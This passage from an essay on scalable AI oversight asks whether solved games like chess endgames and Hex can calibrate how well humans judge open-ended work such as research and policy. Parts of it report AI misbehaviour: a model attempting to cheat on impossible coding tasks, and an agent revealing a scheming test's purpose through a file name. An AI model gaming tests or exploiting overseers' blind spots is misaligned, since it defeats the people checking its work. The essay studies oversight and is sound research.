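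The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect that a model's input data has drifted beyond what the model can handle. The agent tried six statistics, some drawn from inside the model, and when they failed, it concluded that the model's internals offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems.

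Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. This possible bias matters less for the specific faults they named, because other people can check those. Reviewers can reject a bad argument without knowing the answer to the research question. For example, they can see that a few failed attempts don't rule out a useful signal, even if they don't know whether one exists. Confirming that a paper is right is harder, because its argument may contain a mistake that no reviewer noticed.

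The agents could also consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers did later. Kirgis and colleagues don't conclude that it was accurate. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

### Policy

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Only one of these ever occurs, and social scientists call the other the counterfactual. Suppose unemployment falls from 8 to 6 per cent after a government introduces a training programme. The programme reduced unemployment by one point if it would otherwise have fallen to 7 per cent, but increased it by one point if it would otherwise have fallen to 5 per cent. The official statistics are the same in both cases.

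In a randomized trial, researchers can estimate the average effect of a training programme by offering places to some applicants and not to others. They can't do this with a country's new constitution, so they have to compare the country with others or with its own past, and decide which of these are similar enough.

Such decisions can reverse the result. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The researchers' expertise, prior beliefs and identified choices of method explained little of this variation.

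The teams may have disagreed partly because there is more than one reasonable way to measure immigration or support for social policy. But policy questions are rarely more precise, and the teams had an easier task than most policy advisers because they studied the past using existing data and didn't have to decide whether more support for social policy would be good. If an experimenter used one team's conclusion as a label, whether an overseer was marked right or wrong could depend on which team was chosen. An average over all 73 teams would be more stable, but the data might still mislead most of them in the same direction.

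Many outcomes also arrive too late to train or test anyone. The main effects of a pension reform may appear only when today's young workers retire, decades after the overseer approved it. Governments can look at early indicators such as contributions in the first three years, but a reform could raise contributions at first and still leave the system short of money later.

Even a perfect forecast of two policies' effects wouldn't always settle which one to label as better. One pension reform might raise all pensions by 3 per cent, while another raises the lowest pensions by 10 per cent and leaves the rest as they are. The choice between them depends on how much priority the poorest pensioners should have, and people disagree about that. Overseers can check whether a proposal serves a stated aim, but unlike winning in chess, which the rules define, the aim of a policy may be the main thing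 in dispute.

### When reviewers share the same mistakes

If human judgement erred only at random, experimenters could allow for it. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels on a set of accept-or-reject decisions are wrong, and that these errors are independent of the overseer's own. An overseer who is right with probability a will then agree with the labels at a rate of

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

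If 10 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect overseer scores 90 per cent, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82. Both scores are too low, but they are in the correct order, and anyone who knows the labels' error rate can calculate each overseer's true accuracy.

Suppose instead that the wrong labels all come from persuasive but false arguments that deceived the experts. An overseer who falls for the same arguments, and makes no other mistakes, is right 90 per cent of the time but scores 100 per cent against the labels. The perfect overseer still scores 90, so the experiment ranks the worse overseer first. Collecting more labels from the same experts would only make that ranking look more certain.

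In a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement errs systematically on the fuzzy tasks that are hardest to supervise. Most of their examples come from AI safety research, but they also point to the history of science, where whole fields have held on to mistaken ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. Later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In AI safety it may come too late, because a wrong verdict could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

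They also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than those in human work. Reviewers know what human mistakes look like, but an agent may make different ones. For instance, it might put a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

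Another danger is that many pieces of evidence share one weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe. If each independently had a 20 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten misled would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 10 per cent. A reviewer could assess each paper correctly and still be far too confident about the model.

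The evidence for systematic error has to be indirect, because nobody can count the mistakes that all reviewers miss. The error rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite for recent models concern behaviour that people did detect, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks. The errors in FrontierMath are closer to what they fear, since many survived expert review. People found those errors because a mathematical answer can be rechecked with better tools, which is often impossible for a judgement about what an experiment implies.

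### Breaking the work into parts

Much open-ended work contains parts with clear, checkable answers. A reviewer can run an experiment's code to see whether it reproduces the published figures, look up a citation, or add up the costs in a policy proposal. Overseers could split a task into such parts and apply the methods that worked in games to each one.

The two agent-written papers show how much this can leave out. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented any experiments. The work would have passed those checks, but the human reviewers objected to hand-picked data, poorly motivated experiments and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. METR's smaller study of code suggests the same. Formatting faults and inadequate tests were about as common in patches that passed the developers' tests as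 in those that failed, although 15 patches are too few to establish this.

Checks with a clear pass or fail result are more useful for rejecting work than for approving it. One failed test may be enough to reject a program, but a program that passes every test may still do something the user didn't want.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, make use of the fact that people can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be able to tell that a patient's illness is not a heart disease, even if she can't identify it. In their method, each question has K possible answers, and a specialist chosen at random looks only at the answer that falls within his or her field. If the specialist rejects it, that answer becomes a label for what is wrong. From the share q of questions on which an AI system avoids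 the rejected answer, they estimate its accuracy A:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected answer 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70 per cent. Each question has three wrong options, and the specialist has rejected one of them at random, so a third of the system's wrong answers should match the rejected one. If 10 per cent of all its answers match, then about 30 per cent are wrong. At 70 per cent accuracy, this method needs nearly four times as many labels as one that uses correct answers for the same precision.

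The method could work even if no single person can answer the questions. But it needs a list of options with exactly one correct answer, and specialists who reliably recognise what is outside their field. Nobody can draw up such a list for a research plan or a draft law.

Bowkis and colleagues see two further obstacles. The first is that some parts of a task remain fuzzy even after it is split. To decide whether a new model is safe, someone may have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model, and experts may disagree. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

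The other obstacle is combining the parts. In a deductive argument, the conclusion is true if the premises are true and every step is valid, so a judge can look for a single faulty step. Evidence about safety consists of probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers, and Bowkis and colleagues think no existing oversight method combines these satisfactorily. One of their proposals is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can examine closely. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and the researchers would score its predictions. That score is crisp, but it measures how faithfully the agent condensed the research, so a condensed version could score perfectly even if the original conclusions were wrong.

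## Whether a game's difficulty scale can be matched to other tasks

Plotting overseers' accuracy against depth treats depth as a measure of difficulty. In the counter game, depth matters a great deal to someone who has to try out moves, but it makes no difference to a player who knows the rule about multiples of three. A pile of ten counters allows 89 sequences of moves, and a pile of thirty allows more than 1.3 million. So depth is a rough guide to how much searching a position demands of a player who knows only the rules of the game. Human overseers usually know more than that, so only an experiment can show whether deeper positions are harder for them.

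### What depth measures in chess

Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, ran such an experiment with a task close to oversight. They recruited 3,966 online chess players and showed each one 25 endgame positions, with one legal move highlighted in each. The players had between five and 45 seconds to decide whether the move won, drew or lost against perfect play. All three answers were equally likely, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. The median participant judged 15 of the 25 moves correctly. The error rate rose roughly linearly as depth increased from 0 to 50. It also rose with the number of replies open to the opponent, which they call width.

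Salant and Spenkuch also studied 227 million decisions from real games in which the player had at least one winning move. Players failed to choose a winning move about 6 per cent of the time, and more often when even the quickest win was long. When a winning move was about 18 moves deeper, players were about 14 percentage points less likely to choose it. Some may have preferred quick wins. But among winning moves of equal depth, players were also less likely to choose those that left the opponent more replies, which that preference can't explain.

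This is good evidence that depth tracks difficulty for people judging chess moves in a hurry, up to a depth of 50. Some wins in the seven-piece tables take ten times as long. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, it would be no better than guessing well before that depth, and another hundred moves would then not affect the overseer's accuracy.

Even at moderate depths, a deeper position can be easier for people to play. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) analyses 24 games in which masters had a queen against a rook, an ending where the longest win takes 31 moves. The masters never gave the win away, but 32 per cent of their moves delayed it. They had the most trouble at depths of about 7 to 15, where on average they made no progress, and their error rate fell again in deeper positions. Jansen suggests that masters can calculate the shallow positions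 to the end. In the deep ones, more of the available moves are best, and rules of thumb such as bringing the king away from the edge work well. The games contain only 245 moves by the stronger side, so the error rates by depth are rough, and delaying a win is a lesser fault than losing it. Still, an overseer who relied on the same rules of thumb might do better at depth 25 than at depth 12.

A given depth also doesn't mean the same thing in different endings. Rook against knight and queen against rook both have only four pieces, and the longest win takes 27 moves in the first and slightly more in the second. Yet Jansen's subjects rarely gave away the win with the queen, while so many of their rook-against-knight games ended early that he replaced them with a written test of 60 positions. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, built a table for the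 rook-against-knight ending and found, against his expectations, that correct play was hard even for masters. Comparing depth 20 in chess with a code review therefore requires specifying the ending.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used endgame tables to build a different measure. They call a move a blunder if it worsens the position's value for the player who makes it. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is

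β = b / n,

which is the chance that a player who moved at random would blunder. With twenty legal moves, of which fifteen give away the win, β is 0.75.

They scored 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by tournament players, all in positions with at most six pieces. A simple formula fitted the error rates quite well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The blunder rate is then

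β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. According to the formula, when half the available moves are blunders, amateurs blunder about 6 per cent of the time and tournament players about 1 per cent. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38 and 8 per cent.

Anderson and his co-authors then compared difficulty with skill and time. They took 600,000 of the amateurs' decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a simple classifier to identify the blunders.

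| What the classifier knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50% |
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

A player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200, but raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by those 600 points. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Skill still mattered when Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed. In 25 positions with enough data, the player's rating alone correctly predicted 62 per cent of the outcomes.

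In code review, too, the number of missed errors might depend more on the program than on the reviewer. But nobody can calculate the blunder potential of a research project, because open-ended tasks have no complete list of possible next steps and no labels for which steps are blunders.

Blunder potential also measures how hard it is to choose a move, whereas an overseer has to judge a move that someone else has chosen. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty legal moves in a position are blunders. A player will find the position dangerous, but an overseer who rejects every proposal without looking will be right 95 per cent of the time if the proposals are random. If a strong system proposes the moves, that overseer will usually be wrong. How hard a position is to oversee therefore depends partly on who proposes the moves, which an endgame table doesn't record.

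### Putting two tests on one scale

Even if researchers agreed on a good measure of difficulty for chess positions and another for code reviews, they would still have to work out which code reviews are as hard as which positions. The two usual ways to put tests on the same scale are to include some of the same questions in both or to have some of the same people take both.

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, shows how this works. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

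P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73 per cent and an advantage of two units to 88 per cent. A disadvantage of one unit lowers it to 27 per cent and a disadvantage of two units to 12 per cent.

The formula includes only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary. If researchers fitted the model to chess positions and code reviews separately, a position and a review that both have a difficulty of 1 may not be equally hard.

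Suppose two invented overseers, Ana and Ben, look for errors in both chess and code. The researchers set Ana's ability at 0. She finds 73 per cent of the errors in endings at depth 20 and 27 per cent at depth 60, which puts the difficulty of these tasks at −1 and 1. In code, she finds 50 per cent of the errors in short reviews and 12 per cent in long ones, which puts the difficulty of these reviews at 0 and 2. Ben has done only the chess tasks so far, and his results give him an ability of 1.

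| Task | Difficulty | Ana (ability 0) | Ben (ability 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings at depth 20 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| Endings at depth 60 | 1 | 27% | 50% |
| Short code reviews | 0 | 50% | 73% (predicted) |
| Long code reviews | 2 | 12% | 27% (predicted) |

The short reviews now lie halfway between the two sets of endings, and researchers can test the predictions for Ben, as the fifth premise requires. But this depends on Ana's scores in code, which researchers can calculate only if someone knows where the errors are. That may be possible for the long reviews in the example. If a program is so complicated that no person can tell whether it is safe, nobody can calculate what share of its errors Ana found, so researchers can't place it on the scale.

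Shared questions can't link the two scales either, because a chess position is not a research task, and writing a chess program is an ordinary programming task. Researchers could link the scales through research questions that people have already answered, but this would only place those questions on a common scale. To place harder questions, they would have to predict difficulty from something they can observe without knowing the answer, such as the length of a program, and then trust that prediction beyond the range where they had tested it.

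### One ability or several

The link between the scales also assumes that a single number describes each overseer's skill at every task. Suppose a chess master who has done a little programming replaces Ana. He finds 88 per cent of the errors in a set of endings and 12 per cent of those in a set of programs, so by his results the programs are four units harder than the endings. A programmer who has played a little chess gets the opposite scores, so by her results the programs are four units easier. Averaging the two results would make the tasks seem equally hard, although they aren't equally hard for either person.

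An AI system's abilities can be far more uneven than a person's. A chess engine such as Stockfish plays most endings better than any person but can't review code at all. The Rasch model never gives a chance of success of exactly zero, so no finite number of units could describe how much harder code review is for the engine. The systems that play solved games best are therefore the least suitable for linking games to other work. Researchers could instead use only general-purpose language models, whose abilities in different subjects may rise together more closely. The resulting scale would describe what is hard for those models, and a human overseer might need a different one.

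Under the Rasch model, a test-taker with more ability has a better chance on every question, but this assumption can fail even within chess endings. Anderson and colleagues plotted blunder rates against ratings for individual positions that had occurred thousands of times. In many positions, stronger players blundered less. In several others skill made no difference, and in a few the stronger players blundered more often. Those players had a forced win and could at worst have drawn, so they were not taking a risk for a later advantage. Anderson and colleagues found these positions surprising and did not explain them. There may be few such positions, but they show that a rating from whole games doesn't determine who will do better on every position.

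### Human time, human ratings and model scores

Outside games, researchers have graded difficulty in several ways, including by the time people need to complete a task, as in METR's time horizons. This gives chess and programming a common scale, but tasks that take an expert equally long may not be equally hard to oversee. If an expert takes an hour to solve a chess endgame and an hour to fix a bug, a reviewer might check the fix in a minute by running the program, while checking the chess solution could take another hour.

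The time a task takes also depends on the person. Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even in the same position, presumably because they didn't know what to do. Completion time also can't be measured for tasks that nobody can complete.

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty in their study of easy-to-hard generalization. Three came from people: the school grade a question was meant for, an expert's rating, and the kind of thinking the question required. Three others were the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The last was how readily smaller language models learned to answer the question. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, so all seven seem to capture some aspect of difficulty. But the correlations among them were fairly low, so a question could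 be hard by one measure and easy by another.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to language models' answers, so a question's difficulty score depended only on which models answered it correctly, not on human opinion. They used published results for six sets of questions, most of them in science, mathematics and reasoning, with more than 4,000 models for each set. Newer models that were not used in the scoring also did worse on questions with higher scores, so the scores were not specific to the models that produced them.

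These scores had little relation to what people find hard. In one set of mathematics problems, questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of 0.56. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the questions in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.) In a set covering many academic subjects, the correlation was −0.28. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in school mathematics and −0.08 in competition mathematics.

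Like Lichess puzzle ratings, such scores have a ceiling. If every model fails two questions, the results don't show which is harder. Kordi and colleagues also fitted each of their six sets separately, so a score in one set isn't equivalent to the same score in another. Even with known answers and thousands of shared test-takers, they produced six separate scales and had no need to join them.

### How far training at one level helps at another

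Results about easy-to-hard generalization depend on these choices. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation for their encouraging result: a few easy examples draw out knowledge a model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when the hard ones have less reliable labels. In one of their experiments, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard labels were wrong.

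Their widest gap was between third-grade science and college-level questions. Models got 74 per cent of the benefit with eighth-grade training examples and 57 per cent with third-grade ones, a modest decline for a gap of that size.

Kordi and colleagues found less encouraging results. They sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty score, trained seven language models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. They improved less on more distant groups, and sometimes did worse than before training. A model trained on the easiest tenth of the academic questions improved on the neighbouring tenths, but did much less well from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on the hardest reasoning puzzles made the model worse at easy ones. The pattern varied by subject: on school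 science questions, training at any level made almost no difference, and on school mathematics, one family of models generalized moderately well while the other mostly didn't.

Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated generalization because it relied on human measures of difficulty, which put many questions that models find easy in the "hard" group. They also used ten difficulty levels, where Hase and colleagues mostly used two or three. Hase and colleagues often gave the model about ten solved examples in the prompt, while Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters, sometimes on little more than a hundred questions, which could itself have made the model somewhat worse.

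The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose a model gets 50 per cent of hard questions right without training, 51.6 per cent after training on easy questions, and 52 per cent after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 80 per cent of the benefit of hard training, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Kordi and colleagues can't calculate the share recovered, because they never tested a model on the group it had trained on.

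The disagreement matters for the argument from games because it shows how much a finding about "hard" tasks can depend on the scale. Hase and colleagues measured the gap between training and test in school grades, and Kordi and colleagues measured it in tenths of a set of questions. An endgame experiment would measure it in moves. If training on wins of up to 20 moves still helped with wins of 200 moves, nobody could say whether that gap was wider or narrower than the one between third grade and college. Both studies also needed correct answers to the hard questions. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where almost no amount of human effort can produce accurate labels, such as for unsolved scientific questions.

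### Order without distances

Someone who wants to learn from games can reply that most of this matching is unnecessary, because ranking the chess positions by difficulty, and the code reviews separately, may be enough to support a claim about a trend.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of its values, while on an interval scale equal differences also mean the same thing. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Depth counts moves exactly, but as a measure of difficulty it is ordinal at best. Going from 10 moves to 20 may make a position much harder for an overseer, while going from 210 to 220 may make it no harder.

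An ordinal scale is enough for several useful findings. If accuracy falls with depth, it also falls with the logarithm of depth, or with any other measure that ranks the positions in the same order. Likewise, if debate between two AI systems beats a single adviser by 5 points on easy positions and by 20 on hard ones, its lead grows with difficulty however far apart the scale places the positions. Researchers could then check whether its lead also grows with program size in code reviews.

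The shape of an accuracy curve depends on how difficulty is measured. Suppose overseers are right 90 per cent of the time at depth 10, 80 per cent at depth 20 and 70 per cent at depth 40. The decline seems to level off when plotted against depth, but is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of depth. A claim that oversight declines gently or collapses suddenly as tasks get harder therefore requires knowing how much harder one task is than another, not only which is harder.

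The order of difficulty also has to come from something other than the overseers' own failures. If researchers call a task hard because overseers get it wrong, overseers will do worse on hard tasks by definition. Depth avoids this problem because a program calculates it without any input from overseers. For code, researchers could use the size of the program or an expert's advance estimate of how long the review will take. Either might put the reviews in the wrong order, as depth did for chess masters with a queen against a rook. Researchers can check the order by scoring overseers on programs whose errors are known, but for harder programs they would have to assume that it still holds.

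## The size of the state space

Another objection to learning from games is that they are small. Every position in an endgame table belongs to a finite list, and a method of oversight may work there only because that list is finite. In a small ending, unlike in most research projects, an overseer can go through the opponent's replies one by one, and many of the positions may have been in an AI model's training data.

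The objection combines three different things. The first is the number of states, where a state is a full description of a situation, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard and whose turn it is. The second is how long play lasts and how many choices each turn offers. The third is whether a fixed list of states exists at all. Researchers can study the first two by comparing games, but they learn much less about the third that way, because every game has such a list.

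### How many positions there are

Nalimov, Haworth and Heinz needed 30.6 billion table entries to cover all chess endings with three to five pieces (*Space-Efficient Indexing of Chess Endgame Tables*, 2000). Endings with seven pieces have 423,836,835,667,331 different legal positions, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the Lichess site. The seven-piece tables took five months to compute and fill 18.4 terabytes.

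In *Counting endgame positions*, Kryukov counted 38,603,956,906,065,185 positions with two to eight pieces, though he cautioned that it's hard to be sure of such a number without independent verification. Adding the eighth piece multiplies the total by about ninety. Complete eight-piece tables, which Lichess describes as "not on the horizon", would fill about 1,700 terabytes if they took as much space per position as the seven-piece ones.

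The partial table *Op1* covers eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. The builders could therefore skip most other eight-piece endings. *Op1* holds about 500 trillion (5 × 10¹⁴) positions, or 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions. The builders have also solved some nine-piece positions with two such pairs of pawns.

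The number of positions in chess as a whole is known only through estimates and upper bounds. *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames* reports that Claude Shannon estimated about 10⁴³ in 1950 and Victor Allis later estimated 10⁵⁰, but that John Tromp has since shown an upper bound of 2¹⁵⁵ (about 5 × 10⁴⁶), which is lower than Allis's estimate. The figure depends heavily on which positions are counted. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) excludes positions with promoted pieces and gives a total of fewer than 4 × 10³⁷.

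The usual figures for the other large games are about 5 × 10²⁰ positions for checkers, 10²⁸ for Othello and 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* gives the total number of legal checkers positions as 39 trillion, but that figure counts only the positions with ten pieces or fewer in the endgame database that helped to solve the game.

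| Positions | Approximate number | What is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, three to five pieces | 3 × 10¹⁰ | every position |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4 × 10¹⁴ | every position |
| Chess, two to eight pieces | 4 × 10¹⁶ | up to seven pieces, and 1.3% of those with eight |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | the starting position, and all endings with up to ten pieces |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | the starting position, according to a 2023 preprint |
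| Chess | at most 5 × 10⁴⁶ | endings only |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | small boards and some endings |

The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how long it lasts. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) compares Connect Four with Pentago, in which players place a piece and then rotate a quarter of the board. Players have at most seven moves to choose from each turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, but the paper's agents took 25.4 turns on average to finish a game of Connect Four and only 16.8 to finish one of Pentago. The seven-piece chess tables include a position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (turns by one player) before White makes a winning capture. Games of Go usually end much sooner, although Go has vastly more positions.

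An overseer who judges a single move will never see most of the game's positions. The amount of checking depends on what can follow that move, so a late Go position with three sensible replies may take less checking than a queen ending in chess.

### Tasks without a list

Even in chess, someone has to decide what belongs to a state. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Two identical boards may therefore have different values, depending on how many moves the players have made since the last capture or pawn move. The seven-piece tables on Lichess account for this rule, but the distances in *Op1* do not.

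The size of the state space for a pension reform depends on how someone describes the reform. If an adviser describes it by the retirement age (60 to 70, in whole years), the contribution rate (10 to 25 per cent, in steps of half a point) and whether pensions rise with wages or prices, there are 11 × 31 × 2 = 682 possible reforms. Adding ten optional clauses raises the number to 698,368. The adviser could instead describe a reform by the text of the bill. There are 10⁴⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill 200,000 character spaces from a set of a hundred symbols, far more than the number of positions in Go, but nearly all of them are gibberish and many of the rest mean the same thing.

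An overseer could compare all 682 reforms on the list. But the list leaves out helping older people stay in work without changing their pensions. It also treats two reforms as the same if they share three settings, even if the pension office can administer only one of them. An overseer who has checked the whole list could approve a bad reform for either reason, and checking the list again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

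Research also has no complete list of possibilities. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gave up on a model's internals after trying six statistics that failed, as if there were no others to try. Software is between games and research. A program on a given computer has a finite number of memory states, but a list of them doesn't include what the user wanted the program to do.

A larger game adds more states of a kind its rules already define. Experiments with increasingly large games can therefore answer objections about the number of states or the length of play, but they don't resolve this problem.

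### From small boards to larger ones

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested whether results from small games predict results in larger ones. Jones used Hex, which has the same rules on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 agents by the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages, and had these play about 700 million games against each other. He used the program MoHex as a fixed standard because it plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

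He rated the agents by Elo, a system in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten times for every loss. Jones set perfect play at zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating on each board follows roughly

rating = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430b − 4400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and b is the width of the board. Setting the rating to zero gives the cost of perfect play: about 7 × 10¹² operations on a 5 × 5 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on a 9 × 9 board. Each step up in board size multiplies the cost by about seven.

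When Jones fitted such curves to small boards only, they predicted the results on larger boards accurately, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more of the small boards to the fit. This is good evidence that performance need not collapse once a game has too many positions to list. Each cell can be empty or hold either player's piece, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill a 3 × 3 board and at most 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸, ways to fill a 9 × 9 board. Over the same range, the compute needed for perfect play rises by a factor of only about 118,000, so the agents evidently didn't have to learn the positions one at a time.

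Jones predicted how much training a larger board would require, but he trained new agents for each board and did not move trained agents from one board to another. He could check the predictions only up to 9 × 9, the largest board for which he had a perfect opponent. He also warned that the smooth trend might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. An oversight experiment could still copy the design. Researchers could measure how well overseers judge moves on boards from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7, predict their accuracy on 8 × 8 and 9 × 9, and then check the predictions.

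Neumann and Gros kept the games fixed and varied the size of the agents' neural networks and the amount of training. They checked the agents against a perfect solver in Connect Four and a nearly perfect player in Pentago. In both games, the expected score of one agent against another depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) their networks have, N₁ and N₂:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (N₂ / N₁)^α)

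The exponent α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so an agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should score about 65 per cent in either game. The trend held until the largest agents approached perfect play. In Connect Four, those agents came within ten rating points of the solver, so they should score about 49 per cent against it.

Such close agreement between two quite different games is encouraging, but other numbers from the same study did not match as well in a third game, Hex. Playing strength also rose as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. Neumann and Gros calculate from Jones's data that the exponent for Hex would be about 1.3, and they don't know why it is so much higher. All three games show a similar trend, but a forecast for Hex based on the Connect Four exponent would have been badly wrong. Neumann and Gros also applied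 their formula to the original AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and found that networks up to a hundred times larger might have played better with the same training compute. They leave open whether the formula applies to games as large as chess and Go.

Later work found that even the trend fails in some other games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell, so someone who had studied only the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted further improvement. Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, which shows that the agents had not simply reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros found that play in these two games converges on a fairly small set of endings, which therefore come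 up very often in training. The largest networks got better at these late positions and worse at the early ones, which mattered more.

Jones varied board size, and Neumann and Gros varied network size and training. Each study extrapolated along one quantity within one family of tasks. Both measured how well agents play, and neither included an overseer. A research project differs from Hex in much more than one quantity.

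### Mistakes in games small enough to list

If being able to list every position made a game safe, AI systems should make few mistakes in the smallest games. Kong and colleagues, whose agents never played a perfect game of Connect Four, also trained agents on Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The upper left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses.

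On square boards, the first player has a simple way to win. The player first takes the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line until only the poison is left. In the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 games that Kong and colleagues print, the agent found this method and made no mistakes.

The agents did much worse on boards that were one column wider than they were high. All 60 games on a 9 × 10 board contained at least one mistake, and when a winning move existed, the agents chose one only 61 per cent of the time. On a 10 × 11 board the figure was 47 per cent. The number of positions doesn't explain the difference, because the agents found the 9 × 10 board harder than the 10 × 10 board, which allows 184,756 positions, twice as many. The apparent reason is that the copying trick no longer works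 on the wider boards. A forecast for the 9 × 10 board based on results from the 9 × 9 board would therefore have been wrong.

The training runs were modest, with 7,000 self-play games on each of the wider Chomp boards and 14,000 in Connect Four. Longer training might have removed some of the mistakes. The strong Connect Four agents of Neumann and Gros make that plausible, although a score against a solver is an easier test than a check of every move. Kong and colleagues report no matches against people, so their experiments don't show that these agents were superhuman.

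Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program built on the AlphaZero method, and by 2020 it had surpassed AlphaZero's published strength. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested it on all the non-trivial three- and four-piece endings, using every position in which a wrong move could change the result. Their score counts only moves that worsen the position's value, so unlike the score for Connect Four, it does not penalize slow wins.

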